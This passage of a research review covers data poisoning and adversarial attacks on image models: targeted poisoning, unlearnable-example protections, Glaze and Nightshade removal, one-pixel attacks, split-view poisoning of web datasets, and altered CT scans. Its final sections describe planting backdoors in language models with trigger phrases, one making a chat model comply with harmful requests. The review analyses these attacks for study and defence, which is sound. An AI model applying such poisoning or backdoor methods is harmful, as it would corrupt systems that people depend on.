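*SAGE* (October 2026) includes tests of feature-collision and gradient-matching attacks on undefended ResNet-18 networks, with 500 altered images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The feature-collision tests used transfer learning, while the gradient-matching tests used networks trained from scratch.

| Largest change to a value | Feature collision | Gradient matching |
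|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 15% | 75% |
| 16/255 | 25% | 95% |
| 22/255 | 35% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 15% and 35% is only four successes. Even so, feature collision did far worse than in the original dog-and-fish experiment, even though it used 500 altered images instead of one. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials at 8/255, compared with the 45% that Geiping and colleagues reported for the same limit, network and share of altered images. This suggests that the result depends heavily on the details of training.

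The attack's success also depends on the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10 as each of the other nine classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight training runs, while 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them.

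Xu and colleagues found that they could often predict how hard a test image would be to target without running an attack. They trained many networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image got the right label during training. Images that the networks nearly always classified correctly were harder to attack. For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time against the 50 hardest targets by this measure and 93.83% against the 50 easiest. Feature collision, tested on transfer learning, succeeded against 1.2% of the hard targets and 28.4% of the easy ones.

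The success rates for easy targets may be somewhat inflated, because a clean network may already have given some of those images the wrong class the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class from a later comparison for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for the earlier figures. Their measure of difficulty also did not consistently predict success on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

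Altering more images doesn't always make up for a difficult target. In one test on hard targets, raising the share of poisoned images from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. An attacker who can choose among many targets therefore has a much better chance of success than one who needs a particular photograph misclassified.

### Damaging the whole model

*Trainwreck* lowers a model's overall accuracy without changing the number of images in any class or altering any pixel value by more than 8/255. Zahálka first uses a pretrained network to estimate which other class each class most resembles, then trains a second network on the data and uses it to compute one pattern per class that pushes its images towards the similar class. For example, the pattern for cats might make them look more like dogs to a network. The attacker can add the pattern to any number of images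 in the class.

Zahálka altered every training image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained three networks for 30 epochs. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on unaltered test images.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, altered | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 89.62 | 11.46 | 68.76 | 1.57 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 88.08 | 12.11 | 63.09 | 1.35 |
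| ViT-L-16, pretrained | 97.95 | 96.00 | 85.63 | 77.88 |

The accuracy of the two networks trained from scratch fell almost to chance. The third network, a large vision transformer, was pretrained on ImageNet, and only its last layer was trained on the altered data. It lost about 2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100. Mislabeling a quarter of the images hurt this network more, but a reviewer could spot the wrong labels much more easily.

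Altering less than half of the images had little effect. Altering between 50% and 80% caused a moderate loss of accuracy, which developers might blame on their own mistakes, and accuracy fell steeply only above 80%. An attacker therefore needs write access to most of the stored data to cause even a moderate loss.

Zahálka attributes the damage to the altered training images no longer resembling the test images. Shortcut learning could also be the cause, since every altered image of a class carries the same pattern. That would explain why the damage is so much greater when few clean images remain to show the class without the pattern. The paper doesn't test this explanation, which could be done by adding one class's pattern to images of another class. Other researchers don't seem to have published any later tests of *Trainwreck*, so its results rest on one paper and two collections of very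 small images.

### Alterations that protect the owner

Data owners also make small changes to their own images to stop others from training on them without permission. Error-minimising noise and One-Pixel Shortcut can both serve this purpose. These changes may be technically the same as an attacker's, and the same remedy may work against both. *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) used one cleaning method both against poisoning and against marks that owners add to detect later who trained on their data.

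A data owner usually controls only part of what a company collects. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on a clean half of a data set reached 91.16% accuracy. When the researchers added protected images to that half, accuracy fell to 69.68%, so including the protected images was worse than leaving them out. *Trainwreck* had little effect when half of the images stayed clean, which suggests that the type of alteration matters as well as the share of images altered.

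Protection that works against training from scratch may fail when a company starts with a pretrained network. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained all layers of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on clean test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84.10 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| Error-minimising noise | 61.82 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
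| BAIT, their own method | 14.40 | 20.77 | 14.37 |

Error-minimising noise gave almost no protection on CIFAR-100 but worked fairly well on the house numbers in SVHN. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the network's pretrained features, which let it connect objects with labels before it came to rely on the noise. The protection gradually returned as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of objects and animals, so features learned from it may be less useful for recognising digits, which would explain the SVHN result.

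BAIT is designed to override these features. It repeatedly trains a network to give protected images their true labels, then adjusts the noise so that the network classifies a cat as "dog" when the pattern for "dog" is added. Because the pattern has to outweigh the visible content, it is more likely to influence a pretrained network. The other earlier methods that Li and colleagues tested gave mixed results. With one, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 23.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42%.

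A company can also process the images before training. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, trained a network on protected images until it relied on the protection. They then searched for the combinations of blurring, rotation, colour changes and other distortions that most increased the network's loss. A ResNet-18 trained with these distortions reached 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images protected with error-minimising noise. Choosing the distortions at random gave 77.29%, so the search added little in this case. On two types of protection not used in the search, random distortions worked better. A company may therefore not need to know exactly how an owner protected the images.

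### Glaze, Nightshade and their removal

Artists use similar tools against image generators, models that produce pictures from written descriptions. Of the two best-known tools, Glaze makes it harder for a model to pick up an artist's style, while Nightshade makes the model associate the style with unrelated concepts (University of Cambridge, 2025). The two tools had more than 8.8 million downloads by June 2025, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

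*Nightshade* (2023) presents its tool as a deterrent to companies that ignore artists' requests not to use their work. The paper argues that the tool would work even if a company learned to detect the altered pictures, because the company would then have to leave them out, as the artist wanted.

This argument fails if the company can restore the pictures. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detects the alteration, learns its characteristics from publicly available examples and removes it. The University of Cambridge reports that, in the team's experiments, the method detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection.

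A company may not even need a specialised tool to remove the protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and Balde (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a simple written instruction. Across eight case studies and six protection schemes, this removed the protection more effectively than specialised methods did and left the pictures useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them.

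Once others have downloaded a protected picture, the artist can't update the protection on those copies, and companies can keep them until a better removal method appears. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that it is inherently hard for protection tools to stay effective against future methods, and that anyone can still imitate a style from older, unprotected works.

Secret tampering is harder to counter in this way. A company that collects art online can expect to find images altered with Glaze and Nightshade, and it can run both tools itself to study their effects. But if someone secretly edits a developer's stored images, the developer may have no reason to think they need cleaning.

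## Can one changed pixel fool a model trained on clean data?

Changing one pixel can fool a model trained on clean data on some images. The attacker usually has to search separately for each image, because the model, unlike the networks of Alberti and colleagues, hasn't learned to respond to one fixed pixel.

### When one value is enough

Suppose a linear model multiplies each value in an image by a weight, adds up the results and answers "airplane" if the total

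s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

is above 0. If an airplane photograph scores 0.5, its margin is 0.5, and the attacker has to lower the score by more than that to change the answer. Changing the value xᵢ by an amount d changes the score by wᵢd. One change is therefore enough only if wᵢd is negative and larger in size than the margin.

Each value has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far the attacker can lower the score. The largest drop comes from setting the value to 0 if its weight is positive, which lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, or to 1 if its weight is negative, which lowers it by |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ). Changing a whole pixel can lower the score by the sum of the drops for red, green and blue.

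The table compares two linear models for images with 3,072 values. It shows how much each kind of change can lower the score, provided the changed values stay within their allowed range.

| Weights in the model | One value changed fully | All values changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of size 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| One weight of size 0.8, the rest 0 | 0.8 | 0.025 |

With a margin of 0.5, many tiny changes fool the first model and one large change fools the second. Many researchers attribute the weakness of neural networks to tiny changes adding up across thousands of values. Su and colleagues argue that their one-pixel results make this explanation unnecessary. The example suggests a weaker conclusion, since a model can be vulnerable to either kind of change without the other, and a real network may be vulnerable to both.

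A neural network is not linear, but it behaves almost like a linear model when the change to the image is very small. The weights are then the gradient of the margin, and they differ from image to image. A full change to a pixel is too large for this approximation. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change a few pixels, proves a limit on the error. Let v be the change to the pixel's three colour values, and let λ be the fastest rate at which the gradient can vary as those values change. The linear prediction is then wrong by at most

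λ‖v‖² / 2.

For a full change to all three colours, ‖v‖² can be as large as 3, so the error can reach 1.5λ. If each colour changes by only 8/255, the maximum error is about 1,000 times smaller. The study also compared predicted and actual changes in the margin on a standard ResNet-18, partway through searches that had already altered a few pixels. The correlation was −0.09, so the predicted sizes were useless, and an attacker has to try a pixel on the model to learn its effect.

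### How Su and colleagues searched

Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by trial and error. It doesn't need the network's parameters or gradients, only the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. For an attack aimed at a particular wrong class, the search goes as follows:

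1. Draw 400 candidates at random.
2. Create 400 new candidates by combining existing ones.
3. Apply each new candidate to the original image and record the probability of the target class.
4. Compare each new candidate with the old one that has the same number in the list, and keep whichever gives the higher probability.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the target class exceeds 50%.

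On ImageNet, Su and colleagues instead tried to lower the probability of the correct class and stopped when it fell below 5%.

The formula they print for step 2 contains an error. It combines three randomly chosen candidates a, b and c as

new candidate = a + 0.5 × (b + c),

whereas standard differential evolution uses a + 0.5 × (b − c). Suppose the three candidates have horizontal positions 10, 20 and 16. The standard formula gives 12, a small step away from 10, but the printed one gives 28. On average, the printed formula doubles every number. Positions in a 32-pixel-wide image start with an average of 16.5, so the average new position would be 33, outside the image.

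*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) prints the plus sign again but explains in words that the method adds the difference between two candidates, so the plus is almost certainly a misprint. The minus sign also makes the search work better over time, because the steps are large while the candidates are scattered and become smaller as they gather around a promising pixel.

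A 32 by 32 image allows about 17 billion combinations of position and colour, and a search of 100 generations tests only one in 430,000 of them. The search often needed fewer generations, taking between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on average to produce a successful image on three CIFAR-10 networks. The colour changes were large, with each colour value shifting by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255.

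### Why the best-known success rates are too high

Su and colleagues tested the original CIFAR-10 test set and a version from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The table gives the percentage of images for which changing one pixel switched the network's answer to any other class. It also includes results for a simpler attack that tried random pixels and colours.

| Network | Kaggle set, random pixels | Kaggle set, evolved pixels | Original test set, evolved pixels |
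|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 49.70 | 68.71 | 22.60 |
| Network in Network | 41.72 | 72.85 | 35.20 |
| VGG-16 | 15.57 | 63.53 | 31.40 |

People usually quote the Kaggle results, but the images in that set made the attack easier. Some were blurred, rotated or clipped, and some already had random bad pixels. Su and colleagues also included images that the networks misclassified before the attack, which made up 12% to 15% of the set. They seem to have counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's original prediction, so these images were not automatic successes. But networks often have low confidence in their wrong predictions, which makes a small change more likely to alter them.

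The attacks on the original test set used only images that the networks had classified correctly. Their success rates, between 22.6% and 35.2%, are a better guide to how often changing one pixel fools a working model. The comparison is not exact, because two of the networks had also been changed slightly.

Causing one particular error was much harder. On the original test set, the search produced the chosen wrong class in only 3.6% to 6.0% of attempts. Some pairs of classes were easier than others. Models often misclassified altered images of cats as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles, and they mistook ships for airplanes much more often than the reverse.

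The random attack could show how common vulnerable pixels are, but the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. One passage gives 100 random tries per image, while another gives 80,000 evaluations for both methods. A success rate of 49.70% would mean that many images have plenty of vulnerable pixels if it took only 100 tries, but it would be far less surprising after 80,000. The 80,000 figure also doesn't fit the evolutionary search, which creates only 40,000 new candidates in 100 generations.

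On ImageNet, the attack succeeded against AlexNet for 16.04% of the images. Su and colleagues tested only 150 images, so sampling error alone is about 6 points either way. An attacker who searched longer might also succeed more often. The images were resized to 227 by 227 pixels, but the number of candidates wasn't increased, so the search tried fewer candidates than each image has pixels.

An attacker can make the change less visible by spreading it over more pixels. In their 2018 paper, Su and colleagues altered five pixels and favoured candidate edits with small colour changes. The average change per colour value fell to between 15 and 23 steps. The attack still succeeded for 61% to 78% of images on three CIFAR-10 networks, and for 31.87% of ImageNet images on AlexNet. These rates may also include images that the network already misclassified before the attack.

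### How much the position matters

In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) tested whether a successful one-pixel change still works elsewhere in the same image. They searched for such changes in 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting only attacks on images that the network had classified correctly. The search succeeded for 1,638 images on a ResNet and 2,934 on LeNet, a small early network. For each success, they restored the pixel and made the same colour change at another position.

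At a random position, the change fooled the ResNet 3.1% of the time and LeNet 4.9%. At one of the eight adjacent pixels, the rates were 31.3% and 33.1%. Position matters a great deal, but the attacker doesn't always need the exact pixel.

Vargas and Su explain this by receptive fields, the patches of the image that affect each unit in a convolutional network. A 3 by 3 pixel filter covers a given pixel in nine positions as it slides across the image. In six of them it also covers the pixel to the right, and in four it covers a given diagonal neighbour. Deeper layers combine the outputs of many filters, so neighbouring pixels affect almost the same units there. Their effects still differ because the filter multiplies each pixel by a different weight, which may be why two out of three moved changes failed.

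Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields rather than individual pixels. That is plausible, but adjacent pixels also tend to belong to the same part of an object, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the network's structure from that of the picture's content.

They also compared the outputs of each ResNet layer with and without the changed pixel. In a typical successful attack, the difference started at one spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. This spreading doesn't fully explain why attacks succeed, since many failed attacks showed the same pattern. One failed attack lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, while another with a similar pattern lowered it only from 100% to 99%.

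### What a failed search can miss

Differential evolution can miss a vulnerable pixel. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's internal calculations to search for one. The program treats one colour value as an unknown, v, and runs the network while recording every comparison that depends on v. A solver then looks for a value of v that would reverse one of these comparisons. In the paper's toy example, v starts at 2 and the network compares 6v + 6 with 12, so any v below 1 reverses the result. The program puts the new value into the image, runs the original network and checks whether the label has changed. If not, it tries another comparison.

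They gave this method and differential evolution 15 minutes per image and let each change only one value. The table shows how many of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images each method succeeded on.

| Network | Differential evolution | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 4 | 46 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 85 |
| VGG-16 | 33 | 75 |

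A solver could fool the two-layer transformer on more than half of the images, but only 8% of the differential evolution attacks succeeded, so testing with differential evolution alone would have made the model seem more robust than it was. The solver's advantage depended on the values it chose as well as the position. When Hong and colleagues put random values at the positions their method had chosen, only 1% to 5% of the attempts worked.

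The solver's success rates may overstate how often an attacker who edits image files would succeed. Hong and colleagues didn't exclude images that the networks had already misclassified. They also worked with values on the network's scale from 0 to 1 and make no claim about how realistic the altered images are. A file that stores whole numbers from 0 to 255 can't hold every value on that scale, so rounding could undo some of the changes.

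### Robust accuracy with a few more pixels

Current evaluations usually combine several attacks and allow more than one pixel to change. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried. The standard combination for sparse changes, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two searches that follow the gradient with one that swaps pixels at random. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran it on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 10,000 steps for each search and no limit on how much a pixel's colour could change.

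A standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had these results:

| Pixels changed, out of 1,024 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6% |
| 5 | 5.7% |
| 8 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

An attacker who can change ten pixels can therefore fool this network on almost any image. The study gives no result for a single pixel. Changing three whole pixels still left 20.6% of the images correctly classified, so it is surprising that Hong and colleagues could change the label of 85% by altering one colour value. They used a different ResNet-18, and its training may explain part of their result.

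Larger images offer little protection. A standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet had a robust accuracy of about 17% when 20 of an image's 50,176 pixels (0.04%) were changed, and 2.6% when 50 were changed. It took about seven times as many altered pixels to reduce the ImageNet network's robust accuracy to roughly that of the CIFAR-10 network, although ImageNetTFs images have 49 times as many pixels. The comparison is rough because ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes for the network to confuse.

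The attacks work so well because they can build on partial success. The study illustrates this with a simplified model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and an attack must change 20 pixels, including at least ten helpful ones. A search that moves at random regardless of its results succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while one that swaps a random pixel at each step and keeps the swap only if it helps needs about 300 steps.

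### Models trained against sparse changes

Adversarial training can make a network much harder to fool, particularly if it uses the same kind of change as the attacker. The study tested two existing ResNet-18s trained on images with up to 120 altered pixels. The first, sAT, learned to classify the altered images correctly. The second, sTRADES, also learned to give similar answers to the original and altered versions. The table compares their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of networks trained to resist changes of limited L-infinity or L2 size. The attack is the better of sparse-AutoAttack and the study's own search.

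| Training | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 0.1% | not tested |
| Against L-infinity changes | 44.3% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| Against L2 changes | 59.6% | 31.3% | 4.7% |
| Against sparse changes (sAT) | 71.2% | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Against sparse changes (sTRADES) | not tested | not tested | 58.0% |

Training against small changes spread over the whole image helps when the attacker can alter only five pixels, but most of the benefit is gone at 20. The sTRADES network still classified 58.0% of the images correctly when the attacker could alter 20 pixels. It would probably have misclassified some of the other 42% even without an attack.

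These figures also depend on the choice of attack. sAT's robust accuracy was about 75% against the two gradient-following searches but only 35.2% against random swaps. The network had learned to resist the kind of search used in its training, and its gradients led other gradient-following searches in the wrong direction. A developer who tested it only with the two gradient-following searches would have overestimated its robust accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

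The study's own search avoids this problem by using the gradient only to suggest which pixels to change and which extreme colours to give them. It then runs the network and keeps a change only if the loss moves in the attacker's favour. This lowered the robust accuracy of sTRADES from 61.3% to 58.0%, and a longer run with an earlier version of the search lowered it to 55.3%. A better attack could lower it further, since only a certificate can prove that no change within a given limit will fool the model.

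### What the attacker needs

Evasion with one or a few pixels requires more access to the model than poisoning with a random pixel, because the attacker needs the model's gradients or the ability to query it many times. The study's search computes a gradient at each of its 10,000 steps, which requires a copy of the model. The random search doesn't use gradients, but it requires up to 10,000 queries per image and access to the model's scores.

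Many systems return only a label, so an attacker can't see whether a change has brought the image closer to a wrong answer. Most attacks therefore work backwards from an image that the model already misclassifies. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with a heavily altered image of this kind, restores groups of values to their original colours, and keeps each restoration only if the label stays wrong. A small learning program sets the group size, because large groups use fewer queries early on but fail more often as fewer altered values remain.

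With this method, 75.5% of attacks on a ResNet-50 and 73.0% on a vision transformer produced a chosen wrong class after changing at most 0.5% of the values in the image. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that limit is about 750 values, far more than the 20 pixels in the gradient-based tests. These results are not directly comparable with those tests, because producing a chosen class is harder than causing just any error. On CIFAR-10, the method succeeded 61% of the time with a limit of 1%, or about 30 values.

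### Gaps in the evidence

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published since 2017. Only two supplied complete code, and only four used highly varied data. Most relied on small images like those in CIFAR-10. Few reported how many queries an attack needed, and there is no common benchmark, so comparing success rates across papers can't show which search method is best. One newer search reportedly needs a third as many queries as differential evolution, and another reportedly runs 57 times as fast, but neither figure comes from a common benchmark.

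The success rates on correctly classified images and the 16% on ImageNet don't support the strong claim in the review's abstract that changing one pixel can "reliably" cause confident errors. Later in the review, Morshed and colleagues more cautiously describe one-pixel attacks as mainly a way to study models. They consider the practical threat limited because camera noise, changing light, compression and resizing can destroy the altered pixel. But camera noise and changing light don't protect against someone who edits a stored file. If the system reads that file without compressing or resizing it, the model receives exactly the values the attacker wrote.

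None of the 32 studies measured whether vision transformers resist one-pixel changes better than convolutional networks do. These transformers usually divide an image into patches and process each patch as a unit, which might dilute the effect of one pixel. Hong and colleagues fooled small transformers by changing one value, but the simplest one treated every pixel as a separate unit, so attacking it couldn't show whether larger patches help.

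Results with more pixels are mixed. After changes to 20 pixels, a transformer trained against L-infinity changes had a robust accuracy of 44.6% on ImageNet, compared with 10.5% to 19.1% for three convolutional networks trained against the same kind of change. The transformer may have scored higher only because it was more accurate on clean images. In the label-only attacks by Zhou and colleagues, the transformer was only 2.5 points harder to fool than the ResNet-50.

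## Who could alter real data, and what damage has been shown?

Most of the experiments described so far assume that an attacker can already edit the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that hundreds of papers make this assumption, and ask whether an outsider could get such access. The answer depends on whether the attacker reaches the data at the source, in storage, on the way between two computers, or inside the program that prepares them for training.

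### What access each place requires

| Where | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Source, such as a web page or a supplier | Control of the page, an account that can edit it, or a job with the supplier | Only records from that source, and seldom their labels |
| Storage, such as a hospital archive | Permission to overwrite files, or a way around the permissions | Any stored record, including every image of a class |
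| Transit between computers | A position on the network, and traffic without working encryption or signatures | Whatever passes that point |
| Preparation program, such as a downloader | A way to alter the program or its updates | Every record the program handles |

Changing data at the source requires no break-in, so more people could do it than could tamper anywhere else. They can alter only some of the records, which may be enough for a backdoor that works with a few marked images but is seldom enough to mark a whole class.

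Tampering in transit or in a program can leave the stored originals intact, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious training code did. A widely used tool would be an attractive target. Carlini and colleagues found that one free download program made about three-quarters of the requests they recorded for images in public data sets. They assume the program doesn't tamper with the images, but a doctored version could alter the data of most people who download these collections.

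Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues class even someone who can make any change to a training set as able only to "influence" the model, because the effect is indirect.

### Images behind a published list of links

Collections of hundreds of millions of captioned photographs are expensive to store, and copyright and privacy rules make them hard to distribute. Their maintainers therefore publish a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. The image at an address may have changed since the maintainer saw it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this.

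The researchers concentrated on lapsed domains. Owners rent their website names, and when they stop paying, anyone can register the name and control what the old addresses return. The new owner can replace the images but can't change the dataset's captions or number of entries. This alters the data in place, although the new image can differ from the old one as much as the attacker likes.

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections used to train large image models. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in six of the collections. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

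| Data set | Released | Images, in millions | On lapsed domains | Available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

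Older collections generally have more expired domains, but new ones can have them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, someone could have gained control of 0.1% of its images by buying expired domains for less than $1,000. Those domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the images.

The attack affects only people who download a data set after the attacker takes over the domains. To count them, Carlini and colleagues registered six lapsed domains for each data set and recorded the requests, without returning any images. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and little else. By this strict definition, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

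The researchers tested the harm on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model to match images with captions. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker's class in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack got a chosen harmless picture flagged as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The replacements didn't have to look like the originals, so the tests don't show what subtle edits would do at this scale.

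Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, and six of the data sets now come with a checksum for every image, which the main download program can verify. Three collections released after the first version of the paper had no checksums. PubFig and FaceScrub already had checksums, but most of the download scripts people used ignored them.

Strict checking also discards many harmless images, because website owners resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals.

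### Public pages edited just before someone copies them

An attacker can also exploit brief control of a page. Developers usually train on periodic copies of Wikipedia instead of the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is present when the page is copied stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning because the attacker's edit is copied before moderators undo it.

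They used Wikipedia's public edit history to estimate how accurately an attacker could predict when an article would be copied and how long bad edits last. On the English Wikipedia, about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. From these estimates, they calculated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in a copy. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed because copying them takes less time and is easier to predict.

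These are estimates, since the researchers edited nothing. They expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and they measured how long vandalism lasts when editors notice it. A small, plausible change to a date or a dose could last longer.

They proposed two remedies to Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, whose researchers acknowledged the weakness. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a badly timed edit. Holding each copy for a day before release, so that trusted moderators could correct it, would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% after five minutes.

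### Altered CT scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) examined how attackers could gain access to medical records and what harm they could do. Radiologists open scans from a hospital's central archive. An attacker who controls the archive or its connection to the scanner can alter every scan, while one who controls a radiologist's computer can alter only the scans opened on it.

With a hospital's permission, the team hid a small device between a CT scanner and the archive in 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and found that its images crossed the network unencrypted. The supplier of the archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its customers didn't encrypt this traffic because doing so wasn't common practice.

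The program cuts a small block of lung out of the scan, and a neural network redraws the centre of the block to fit the tissue around it. One network adds cancerous nodules and another removes them. A full scan has about 157 million points and a block about 33,000, so each alteration affects roughly 0.02% of the scan. The program can alter several places in the same scan.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. A program that won a $1 million competition for detecting lung cancer in 2017 diagnosed the same scans. The table shows the number of wrong diagnoses for the 60 altered scans.

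| Alteration | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added to 30 scans | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed from 30 scans | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

The radiologists made only one mistake in 60 diagnoses of the 20 untouched scans, and the software made none, so the tampering clearly caused the errors on the altered scans. However, the paper's figures for those errors are inconsistent. According to its text, the radiologists missed 94% of the removed cancers and the software was wrong every time. The counts in its results table give 90% for the radiologists and 87% for the software.

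The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. There were only five scans of each kind, so each percentage is based on 15 diagnoses.

The team also tried a cruder alteration, pasting nodules from other patients into ten scans, but it didn't work. One of the radiologists recognised all ten as fakes, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted nodules had visible edges and didn't match the noise around them.

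The experiment put no real patient's diagnosis at risk, because the 80 scans came from a public research collection and the hospital test used a dummy. The software had already been trained when it was given the altered scans (an evasion attack), so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model trained on an archive containing such scans.

### Medical misinformation in training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, with false medical articles written by AI. The news report *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* quotes them as finding that "replacement of just 0.001% of training tokens" made models more likely to spread medical errors. That is one token, meaning a word or part of a word, in every 100,000. The amount of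 text stayed the same, as in an in-place alteration, but the replacements were complete articles rather than slight edits.

Standard medical tests for language models failed to identify the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. This may be because the tests mostly measure whether a model answers exam-style questions correctly, and false articles on a few topics barely affect the total score. The team also built a program that checks a model's statements against a database of medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would flag correct advice.

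NYU Langone also says the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4. That can't be literally true, because the team simulated an attack on the Pile, and outsiders can't edit the data OpenAI trained GPT-4 on.

### How many documents does a language model need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text. For the largest models, even 0.1% would be an enormous amount. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The clean text usually came to about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on more of it.

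Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each next token. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

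The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data, unlike in Seddik and Seddik's theory for image triggers.

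Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors, one that made a model switch from English to German and one that made a chat model comply with harmful requests. They planted both by continuing to train existing models. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

The documents in these experiments were added to the training set, but replacing 250 existing documents would produce almost the same set, so the result probably also holds for someone who can rewrite stored text. It doesn't show that slight edits would be enough, because a run of at least 400 random tokens is easy to notice.

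### Backdoors that make a program act

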